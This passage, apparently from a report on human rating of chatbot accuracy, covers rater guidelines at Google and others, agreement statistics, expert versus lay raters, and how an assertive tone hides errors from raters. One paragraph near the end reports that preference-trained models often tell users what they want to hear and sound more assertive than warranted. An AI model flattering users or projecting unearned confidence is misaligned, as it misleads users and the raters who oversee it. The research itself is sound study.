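Companies have published much less about how people rate their commercial chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from leaked documents and from raters who spoke to journalists. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported on instructions for contractors who rated Bard, Google's chatbot, later renamed Gemini. When judging whether an answer was helpful, raters could rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and did not have to check the facts rigorously. Some tasks had a three-minute limit, about a third of the average time Nakano and colleagues' raters spent on a comparison.

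In December 2024, Google changed what Gemini's raters should do with questions they didn't understand. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. The news site TechCrunch saw the internal guidance. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the earlier version told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new version read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise in the subject.

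According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, raters could still skip a task if the prompt or response was missing, or if it contained harmful material that needed a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style, format and other things besides content. It told Engadget that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters would judge only the parts they understood. It added that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. Google has said much the same about its search raters, despite using their scores in training.

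The defence is reasonable if Google keeps judgements of presentation separate from judgements of accuracy. A rater with no medical training can judge whether an answer about a rare heart condition is well laid out. But if Google combines her score with others into one measure of quality, the note about her expertise has to stay with the score. Otherwise, a good score for layout could look like approval of the medical content. Neither the reported guidance nor Google's reply explains what happens to these notes.

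Raters still complained about time limits. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had cut one rater's time for a task from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, check and rate about 500 words per response. Fifteen minutes is more than the three reported in 2023, but it is still very little for specialist claims, which Huang and colleagues estimate can take hours each to check.

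Developers have also been recruiting more specialists. The Guardian described a separate group of "super raters" at GlobalLogic, who worked on subjects that required expertise. Business Insider reported in the same month that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, had laid off about 500 general annotators and planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) described how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted an open model for legal, tax and journalistic work. The company used subject experts to supply training data and directed their work towards areas where existing data was thin.

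Hiring specialists changes what the guidelines need to contain. A tax lawyer doesn't need instructions on how to identify reliable sources of tax law, but she may still need guidance on whether a minor error should outweigh a helpful explanation.

### Published statements of intended behaviour

Some laboratories now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, including rules about accuracy. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and said it intended to use the document as guidance for researchers and raters. That version ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

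The ranking gives raters a general rule for weighing caution against error, which most of the earlier instructions lacked. Two raters who agree on the facts should now also agree that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong guess. But raters can use the ranking only if they know which answers are right. A rater who doesn't know may well choose the more confident answer, which is the worst of the five outcomes if it is wrong.

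Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should be truthful and calibrated, meaning only as confident as the evidence and sound reasoning justify, even if that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. Google has its search raters go by expert consensus on sensitive topics. The page that recommended giving infants peanut early, just before the official advice changed, could fail Google's test and pass Anthropic's. However, a rater would need to be able to assess the peanut trial to apply Anthropic's standard, whereas she can apply Google's by finding the current advice.

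Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and says that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Both companies' documents describe what a good answer is like but don't explain how to check facts, so the rater, human or AI, has to find out whether a particular answer is true.

Smaller developers now write such documents too. Chen and colleagues trained their models to follow constitutions that reflect an institution's own values. For accuracy, they designed rewards for using sources faithfully and citing them correctly. These rewards are closer to the "supported" test in WebGPT than to a general instruction to be truthful.

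## Measuring agreement between raters, and what has been found

The developers of early chatbots usually reported how often their raters agreed. InstructGPT's raters, for example, chose the same output in 73% of comparisons. A percentage like this is easy to understand, but it can make a set of rules look better or worse than it is. Two raters who accept almost everything will agree almost all the time, even if neither can recognise an error.

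### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose raters A and B each accept or reject every claim in two sets of 100. They accept nearly all the claims in one set and about half in the other.

| | Mostly accepted | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 92 | 46 |
| Both reject | 1 | 47 |
| Only A accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Only B accepts | 3 | 3 |

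The raters agree on 93 claims in each set. Cohen's kappa compares this figure with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater accepted as many claims as they actually did but picked them at random. In the mostly accepted set, A accepts 96 claims and B accepts 95. By chance, they would both accept 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2% of claims and both reject 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2%, so p_e is 0.914. Kappa is then 0.016 / 0.086, or about 0.19. In the evenly split set, A accepts 50 claims and B accepts 49, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.86.

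Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected from pooling all the raters' labels and reassigning them at random. For these two sets, alpha is 0.19 and 0.86, the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters, with missing data, and with scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, the related Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and alpha when raters see different items.

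A prevalence-adjusted measure, usually called PABAK, ignores how often the raters use each label. With two labels it is 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.86 for both sets. It is percent agreement rescaled so that 50% always counts as chance agreement.

These measures can differ widely on the same data. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents doing scientific tasks. A language model labelled the steps in the agents' records, for example as hypotheses or tests, and marked the links between them. Three experts reviewed its labels in 25 records. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of 2,492 shared judgements, and PABAK averaged 0.853, but kappa was only 0.067. The researchers consider PABAK more informative because the experts judged nearly all the labels correct, which lowers kappa.

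The experts seldom disagreed, but the low kappa is also informative. One pair of experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 labels but had a kappa of −0.006. With so few disagreements and rejections, kappa can fall below zero only if the two experts never rejected the same label. Their judgements therefore provide no evidence that they would recognise the same mistakes.

An accuracy rater's main job is to recognise mistakes, so it helps to measure agreement on rejections separately. This measure is twice the number of items both raters rejected, divided by the total number of rejections the two raters made. It is 2 / 9, or 22%, in the mostly accepted set and 94 / 101, or 93%, in the evenly split set. Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to report a chance-corrected score instead of percent agreement. Publishing the full table of counts would be safer, because readers could then calculate whichever measure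 they need.

### How rules can raise agreement and lower accuracy

If each claim has only one right label, two raters who label a claim differently can't both be right. Two raters who disagree on 30% of claims therefore can't be right about more than 85% of them on average. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because both raters may make the same mistake.

Instructions can make raters agree more while making them less accurate. Suppose that specialists would reject 20 out of 100 claims. Two raters with loose instructions each correctly reject 14 of the 20 and wrongly reject 8 of the other 80, so each is right about 86 claims. If they make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 77 claims, with a kappa of about 0.34. The developer then tells them to reject any claim that doesn't link to a published study and accept the rest. Thirty claims have no link, but specialists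 would reject only 8 of these. Raters who follow the rule exactly will agree on every claim, and kappa will rise to 1. But each will be right about only 66 claims, 20 fewer than before.

Kraus and Kroll recount a real example of this from television research. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted high agreement between raters on how violent programmes were, and got it. But its categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, in the same class as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

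Before trying to raise agreement, a developer has to decide whether the raters ought to agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of writing instructions. Prescriptive instructions spell out one belief for raters to apply, so that a model can learn to apply it to new cases. Descriptive instructions encourage raters to give their own views, which produces a survey of what people believe. The researchers advise developers to choose one deliberately and tell later users of the data which one they chose.

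When raters disagree under prescriptive instructions, either somebody has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear, whereas under descriptive instructions the disagreement is part of the result. Most accuracy guidelines are prescriptive, which is sensible for a date or a drug dose. On a question that divides specialists, however, whoever writes a prescriptive guideline has to choose one position, and agreement between raters will show only that they followed the guideline. A developer who wants a model to express suitable uncertainty needs to know if, for example, six out of ten specialists accept a claim and four do not.

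Kraus and Kroll would treat disagreement between raters differently depending on how much the task relies on judgement. At one end are tasks where anyone can observe the answer, such as counting the words in a document, and a different answer is a mistake. In the middle are tasks that guidelines can define well but that still leave room for reasonable disagreement. At the other end are judgements that draw on a person's own background and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Rating accuracy can involve all three. Whether a summary copied a date correctly has one right answer, whether a source is reliable is partly a matter of judgement, and whether a true statement is misleading depends on who reads it.

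### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers at news organisations have more time and skill than most raters, and each organisation publishes its own rating scale. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared two of the best-known fact-checkers in the United States, PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. According to Poynter (2017), which covered a preliminary version, she focused on statements by candidates for president and vice-president. Both organisations had checked only about one statement in ten. On these, the preliminary version reported a kappa of 0.52, much lower than social scientists would accept when coding data, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). In the published version, Lim reported that the two agreed fairly well on statements that were plainly true or plainly false, so most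 of the disagreement was over statements in between.

Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating to 521 (69.6%) of the 749 matching claims they both checked. Most of the other 228 pairs of ratings differ because the two organisations divide their scales differently, focus on different parts of a claim, check versions that differ in a small but important detail, or publish at different times, when different facts are known. After adjusting for these factors, their verdicts conflict on only one claim.

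That result is encouraging, but it may overstate how much fact-checkers agree. Someone has to decide afterwards that two fact-checkers focused on different things, and could easily mistake a real dispute about what a claim implies for a difference in focus. Claims that two organisations both check may also be easier to settle than most. Still, the explanations for disagreement are useful to anyone writing a guideline, because it can specify three of the factors in advance: the scale, the exact wording of the claim, and the date by which to judge it.

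Agreement also depends on how finely people have to grade a statement. *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact agreed almost completely on whether the statements by Donald Trump that they both checked were true, but only moderately on how deceptive they were. Bill Adair, who devised PolitiFact's scale, told Poynter that ratings "aren't perfect" but help readers who want to know how accurate a statement is compared with others. That is a fair defence of ratings in journalism, where readers also get the reasoning. A reward model may get only the rating, so a developer has more reason to ask raters separately whether a claim is false and how badly it misleads.

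Agreement statistics such as kappa also leave out claims that only one rater chose to check, so they don't measure disagreement about which claims in a long answer are worth checking.

### Doctors rating medical answers

Claim-level rating should make agreement easier, because raters have less to weigh at once. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-EVAL* with 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had three answers, one from doctors and one each from the AI models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three doctors from a team of six rated each answer in two ways. Under coarse instructions they judged the answer as a whole, and under fine instructions they judged up to six of its sentences separately. Both sets included definitions, criteria and examples.

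The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa. Like PABAK, it calculates chance agreement from the number of available labels, regardless of how often raters use each one. The fine results are ranges because the researchers combined the sentence labels in two ways.

| What the doctors judged | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
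| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

When raters judged one sentence at a time, they agreed more about correctness but much less about relevance. The researchers convincingly explain that a doctor can compare a single sentence with what she knows, but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether that sentence is relevant.

However, the figure of 0.90 may overstate how well the fine instructions worked. The doctors accepted nearly every sentence as correct, much as the raters accepted most of the set of 100 claims, where PABAK was high even though they hardly ever rejected the same claim. The doctors agreed that most sentences were right, but the published averages don't show whether they agreed on which ones were wrong.

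The change in instructions also changed the scores. Answers written by doctors scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged them whole, and 0.99 when raters judged them sentence by sentence. These answers were shorter than the models' answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters judging whole answers mistook length for quality. If so, the sentence-level instructions were fairer as well as more consistent. But the scores alone don't show whether this explanation is right, because raters may also have marked down short answers for leaving out something important, which nobody can see in a single sentence.

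Of these results, the low agreement on risks matters most for the ibuprofen example. A doctor has to think of the danger to the kidneys herself to notice that an answer leaves it out, and these doctors often disagreed about whether an answer had communicated the risks. Bologna and colleagues conclude that changing how people annotate is not enough to fix this, and suggest trying checklists of risks. A checklist for a particular question would work like a rubric for one prompt, with a specialist listing the risks beforehand.

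Fine instructions took about seven and a half minutes per answer instead of four. Rating three sentences gave nearly the same results as rating six, with a correlation above 0.8, and took about as long as rating the answer as a whole. Rating only three sentences works well for comparing two chatbots over hundreds of answers, but poorly for approving a single answer, because if one sentence out of eight recommends an overdose, a random sample of three will miss it five times out of eight.

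Jung and colleagues tried a different remedy, letting raters discuss their disagreements. Two doctors labelled claims from five AI-written conclusions about medical evidence, talked through the cases where they differed, and helped revise the guidelines. They then labelled claims from eight more conclusions. For each claim, they also had to copy out the passage that supported their label and explain it briefly.

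| Judgement | Measure | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Cochrane review support the AI's claim? | Agreement | 64.0% | 72.2% |
| | Kappa | 0.423 | 0.569 |
| Does the AI's conclusion cover a fact from the review? | Agreement | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| | Kappa | 0.547 | 0.684 |

Agreement rose on both tasks, but the evidence is weak. The doctors judged only 50 claims against the reviews before the discussion and 79 afterwards, so a difference of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. The claims were also different in each round, and the later ones may have been easier. Even after the discussion, when the two doctors checked a claim against the same review, they disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

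Over both rounds, their kappa on that task was 0.519. Jung and colleagues call this moderate agreement and consider the labels reliable, while Lim's preliminary version treated a nearly identical kappa as unacceptable. Cut-off points for kappa are conventions, and the level a developer needs depends on how disagreements are handled. Jung and colleagues had a third doctor settle each one, which makes the final labels more trustworthy than either doctor's labels alone. This also takes a lot of time, as the first two doctors spent about six minutes on each fact before the third became involved.

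### Training raters to apply an intelligence standard

The US government has a detailed rubric for a closely related task, evaluating intelligence analysis. After intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001 and misjudged Iraq's weapons, the government set standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Evaluators apply these standards with the rubric, which describes poor, fair, good and excellent work on each criterion. The criteria include how well a report describes its sources, how it expresses uncertainty and whether its judgements are accurate.

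Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman's *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* tested whether newcomers could use the ODNI rating scale. Postgraduate students scored reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students to a report. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between raters. They also compared the students' scores with those of experienced evaluators who knew the problems well.

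Forty-one students who had only read the rubric and asked general questions about its terms agreed with one another at an intraclass correlation of 0.294. Agreement was 0.612 among 36 others who first spent 45 minutes scoring a practice report in small groups and agreeing on a verdict. The students who practised were also more accurate: their scores had a correlation of 0.614 with those of experienced evaluators, compared with 0.293 for the students who did not.

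Several features of the experiment make this result less impressive. The trained students scored the 13 reports that had previously caused the most disagreement, and some of these would probably have caused less the second time even without training. Students who had practised together also scored the same report, so they may have agreed partly because they shared an interpretation that another group wouldn't. With so few reports, the uncertainty range around 0.612 was also very wide, from −0.101 to 0.894. The closer match with the experienced evaluators is better evidence that practice helped, because a group that had only invented its own interpretation would have no reason to move towards theirs.

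With practice, the students became more consistent in judging whether a report expressed uncertainty properly, considered alternatives, dealt with implications and used visual material well. They still disagreed substantially about a report's sources, its logic and the accuracy of its judgements, which are the criteria closest to factual accuracy.

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study in which raters had more training. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays trained for two hours, until they seemed to share an understanding of the rubric, and then scored 64 reports over four days. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was only 0.366. In a discussion afterwards, the raters complained that the rubric rewarded "box-ticking", because a report could earn marks for including something without doing it well. Two raters described faults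 that more consistent scoring would not fix. One said that a report that gave a probability without any explanation could be rated fair, while a report that tried to explain it and got it wrong lost marks. The other said that a report could score highly without answering the question.

The researchers also found that removing the criterion on visual material, which had little to do with these reports, improved agreement almost as much as doubling the number of raters. With three raters, removing it raised the intraclass correlation from 0.608 to 0.759. Dropping a criterion that is both unreliable and unimportant makes sense, but a developer who drops criteria only because raters disagree about them could easily remove the most important ones. In Bologna and colleagues' study, for instance, the first criterion dropped would be whether an answer communicates the risks.

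### Which disagreements better instructions remove

Two raters can disagree about a claim such as "ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril" for four reasons. One of them may misread the claim or press the wrong button. They may interpret the rule differently, for example if one thinks "can" covers an effect seen in a few patients and the other doesn't. They may have found different evidence. Or they may agree on the rule, read the same trials and still disagree about whether the trials establish the effect.

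Slips are the easiest to correct, because a rater who sees her mistake will usually admit it. Rewriting the rules does little to prevent slips. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and short tasks, since people make more mistakes when tired. Researchers can estimate how common slips are by giving a rater the same item twice. Bologna and colleagues did this with only six answers, too few to draw conclusions from.

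Better instructions seem to help most when the rules are unclear. The students who practised with the ICD 203 rubric improved on criteria that a group can define through discussion, such as what counts as considering an alternative. Some raters in the larger study couldn't decide between "fair" and "good" because they needed a level in between, which a revised scale could add. A shared scale would also remove some of the differences between Snopes and PolitiFact.

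Instructions can also prevent disagreements that arise when raters use different evidence, by naming the source and date to judge by. Jung and colleagues, for example, gave both doctors the same Cochrane review. But if the named source is out of date, raters will agree on a wrong verdict.

Some of the disagreement that remains after these measures is real. Jung and colleagues point out that experts may legitimately weigh aspects of the same evidence differently. Instructions can make these experts give the same label by telling them which view to take, and a third expert can break a tie, but neither method resolves the disagreement, though developers often need a single label anyway.

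Apart from the analysis of Snopes and PolitiFact, studies rarely sort disagreements by kind, so it is hard to say how common each kind is. One reason is that raters usually record the label they chose but not the guideline that led them to it, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out. The paper proposes storing both. If two raters disagree and cite different rules, the guidelines need to specify which rule takes priority. If they cite the same rule, having them also record their evidence, as Jung and colleagues did, shows whether they were looking at different sources. If they cite the same rule and the same passage, adding more instructions probably won't help.

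### How many raters an item needs

Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their individual errors. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the standard formula for the average of n raters, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, is:

R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A single rater using the ICD 203 rubric had a reliability of 0.366, from which the formula predicts 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. Marcoci and colleagues observed similar values, 0.608 and 0.897. They recommend at least three raters per report. By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take seven raters.

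More raters make a score more repeatable, but they make it more accurate only if most of them are right. Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of judging a claim correctly, independently of the others. A majority of three will be right 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. If the claim is misleading enough that each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, those figures fall to 35% and 32%. If raters have never heard of the danger to the kidneys, hiring more of them would make a developer more confident in the wrong verdict.

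A developer comparing two AI models also has to choose between more raters per item and more items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations that the two Google researchers ran with collaborators at the Rochester Institute of Technology, using real ratings. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably each combination detected a difference between two models.

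The researchers concluded that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, and that capturing the range of people's opinions often takes more than ten. If the developer only wants to know how often a model matches the majority, adding items is generally better than adding raters. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the balance between items and raters suits the purpose.

The data came mostly from subjective tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is unsafe. The advice to use more than ten raters therefore applies to accuracy mainly where experts are divided. For claims with a definite answer, the finding about majorities is more relevant, and it supports checking more claims with fewer people. Even 1,000 ratings would take specialists 100 hours at the six minutes per fact that Jung and colleagues' doctors needed.

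### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Some raters consistently give lower scores than others. If a strict rater happens to score most of one model's answers, that model will look worse than it is. Others avoid the ends of the scale, which makes good and bad answers look more alike than they are. Companies that mark school tests have dealt with both habits for decades, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of their methods, the many-facet Rasch model, to AI outputs:

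log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that an output gets score k instead of the score just below it. θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ is how strict the rater is (not a measure of reliability here). τ_k is how reluctant that rater is to move up to score k, so her τ values together show whether she avoids the ends of the scale. Software estimates all these parameters together from the ratings.

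Suppose the only scores are pass and fail, θ − δ is 1, and τ is 0. A lenient rater with a strictness of −1 passes the answer 88% of the time, while a strict rater with a strictness of 1 passes it 50% of the time. If the developer knows how strict each rater is, they can estimate the same quality from either pass rate.

The method can only distinguish strict raters from poor answers if the raters' work overlaps. If only one rater scores a chatbot's answers, her low scores could mean that she is strict or that the answers are poor. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend about three to five raters per output, with enough shared items to link every pair of raters, directly or through other raters.

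The researchers tested the method on summaries of news articles from Stiennon and colleagues' project, which 15 trained raters had scored from 1 to 7 on four qualities. On factual accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time. A version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily was 0.50, the highest of the four qualities but still modest. Most raters gave many 7s, which lowers this version of kappa as it does ordinary kappa. They couldn't tell whether the summaries were mostly excellent or the raters were failing to distinguish between them.

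The correction changed the ranking of the systems that had written the summaries. Before it, the AI system with the highest average score was one trained on example summaries. After it, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above both that system and the summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its scores from a strict rater who tended to stay in the middle of the scale.

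This shows how much a ranking can depend on who did the rating, but the new ranking isn't necessarily the right one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the formula to each system separately because they couldn't estimate a single version for all the systems from their data. Within one system's results, it is hard to tell whether all the raters were strict or all the summaries were poor, so comparisons between systems are doubtful. The ranking also combines all four qualities, so it doesn't show which system was the most accurate. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

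Treating strictness as an error is also risky when raters are judging accuracy. If a pharmacist joins a group of raters without medical training, she will fail answers that the others pass, including the one about ibuprofen. The formula will rate her as strict and raise her scores. The researchers suggest flagging raters with extreme estimates so that their supervisors can retrain them. A supervisor should first check the flagged rater's verdicts against evidence, in case she is the only one who noticed the errors.

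## What is lost when non-experts apply the written rules

In studies of a range of rating tasks, non-experts have usually missed more errors than experts. An important exception is a study in which small groups of ordinary Americans judged news articles about as well as professional fact-checkers did.

### Errors and omissions that only an expert suspects

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to see how specialists would do the kind of job that Nakano and colleagues gave their raters. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, chose the better one and explained why in a paragraph. Each question took them 15 to 30 minutes.

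The researchers then analysed 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 written by Nakano and colleagues' raters. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs and the raters in 20. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the raters'. The raters were more likely than the experts to choose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details, qualities people can judge without knowing the subject.

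The comparison is loose because the two groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much, so they had more room to mention everything. The experts' comments are more revealing than the counts. One answer about blood clots implied that blood thinners break clots down, and an expert pointed out that they can't. (They stop clots from forming or growing.) The mistake sounds like common sense, so a rater without medical training would have no reason to look it up. Another expert preferred an explanation of baldness that gave two causes to one that gave only one, but added that both had left out genetics. Someone who didn't know that genetics was a cause would probably have thought the better answer was complete.

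People without specialist knowledge sometimes sense that something is missing from an answer, but they may not be able to identify it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge AI answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before using it. A model developer and a scientist both noticed that the answer lacked important information, but only the scientist could name the missing test and recognised that the answer had confused the order of events. This single example does not show how common the difference is.

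Non-experts can do much worse than experts even with ample time and a search engine. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they averaged more than half an hour per question and could use the web freely. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The questions were meant to be hard to answer by searching, so the gap is probably smaller on the questions people usually ask chatbots.

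A rater who searches must also judge what she finds. Xu and colleagues argue that non-experts can't be relied on to decide whether a document is valid evidence, or even whether it is relevant to the answer. For example, a rater may find a journal article that supports a claim without knowing that later research overturned it, or that the journal publishes almost anything for a fee. She can't tell from a site's reputation, which Google's search raters rely on, whether a particular article is still right.

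### Experts and non-experts on the same task

Some of the difference between experts and other raters has little to do with knowing specialist facts. Several recent studies gave different groups the same language task, which required no knowledge of medicine or law.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Native English-speaking crowdworkers were right 69.0% of the time. Those who also said they were experts in English did no better, at 68.5%. Local students, for whom English was a second language, scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the recruitment site hadn't made clear what it meant by language expertise. A developer who selects raters by self-reported expertise could easily make the same mistake.

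*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowdworkers agreed less with other human coders than those coders agreed with each other, on both the more reliable and the less reliable tasks. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), an expert, students and crowdworkers labelled the opinions expressed in texts, and the expert's labels were the best. The researchers attributed systematic misreadings to ambiguity in their guidelines. They had only one expert, so they couldn't check whether another would have read the guidelines the same way.

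Raters can miss errors even when they have all the information they need. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as consistent with the original text and found factual inconsistencies in 128 of them, about a quarter. A language model had suggested possible errors for the researchers to confirm or reject, so expertise may account for only part of the improvement.

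These studies suggest that raters' training and care matter as well as their knowledge. If raters do badly, the developer should therefore check whether they misread the guidelines before replacing them with specialists. Retraining may help raters who misunderstood a rule, but they won't learn medical facts, such as what blood thinners do, from a general course on the guidelines.

### Confidence mistaken for accuracy

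In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They had several AI models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, secretly telling the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some answers and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

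| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers for every tone. They also ranked the three tones in the opposite order, judging the assertive answers the most accurate when the researchers had found them the least accurate. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked about 300 answers across five versions (the other two varied how complex the language was), so the differences between their figures for each tone are uncertain. But the gap between their figures and the crowdworkers' is too large to be due to sampling.

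Inattention is unlikely to explain the result. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers included some answers written for a different prompt, and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. But the raters also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. Their general impression of each answer had apparently influenced their judgement of its facts.

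Lack of time is a more likely explanation. Hosking and colleagues paid raters 60 pence for each pair of answers, a median of more than £13 an hour. The typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and can't have looked up much.

In a newer study, *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about health problems. People trusted the accurate replies much more than the inaccurate ones, and tone made little difference. However, they thought the chatbot sounded confident even when the researchers had meant it to sound tentative, so the study couldn't really test a tentative tone. Between 11% and 36% of people still judged each of the five inaccurate replies to be accurate. They most often accepted the ones about chest pain and about headaches with disturbed vision, both of which can be emergencies.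 The researchers, not doctors, had decided which replies were accurate.

Doctors did set the standard in an earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). Four physicians sorted answers from GPT-3, an early language model, into high and low accuracy, and about 100 laypeople then judged a selection of answers. The laypeople called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of answers that doctors had written. The low-accuracy group included answers the physicians were unsure about, so laypeople may have been right to accept some of them. Still, they distinguished only weakly between the two groups, which the physicians had separated clearly.

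The look of an answer can matter as much as its tone. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied Reddit users who had asked AI models for legal advice. Some acted on the advice because it looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them. These users had real legal problems, so they had more reason to be careful than a paid rater does.

Training on fallible ratings can raise raters' approval without making answers more correct. Voudouris and colleagues note that models trained on people's preferences often tell users what they want to hear. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

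### When lay groups match fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence in favour of non-expert raters. Facebook gave the researchers articles that its software had selected because they were popular, covered civic or health topics, or seemed likely to mislead. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 of these articles in detail. The non-experts, 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, each read only the headline and opening of 20 articles and spent about 36 seconds on each. Everyone answered seven questions related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

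The fact-checkers' scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The researchers also averaged the scores of small groups of laypeople, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. For groups of eight who could see the article's publisher, this average had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66.

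This comparison slightly favours the lay groups, because the researchers compared each group with the average of three fact-checkers but compared the fact-checkers with one another individually. An average is more stable than a single fact-checker's scores. If a fourth fact-checker's scores correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the three, they would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the three. The group of 22 came close to that, which is still impressive for people who had read only a few lines.

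News headlines suit this method for several reasons. Most headlines in the study were implausible enough for ordinary knowledge of the world to raise doubts. Republicans and Democrats may be too generous to different stories, and a balanced group cancels out some of this bias. Small errors in the scores also do little damage in the use Allen and colleagues suggest, which is moving doubtful articles down a news feed.

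The groups did less well when they had to judge a single article. Groups of 26 correctly classified 82.6% of articles as true or not true when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74.2% when they weren't. The researchers stress that individual participants were often wrong, and that the results might not hold for stories whose facts are changing quickly.

Similar groups could probably judge a chatbot's answers about celebrities, sport or well-known public events. They would be much less useful for the ibuprofen answer, because most people have never heard of the danger to the kidneys, and including both Democrats and Republicans does not make up for that.

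### What a majority can and can't correct

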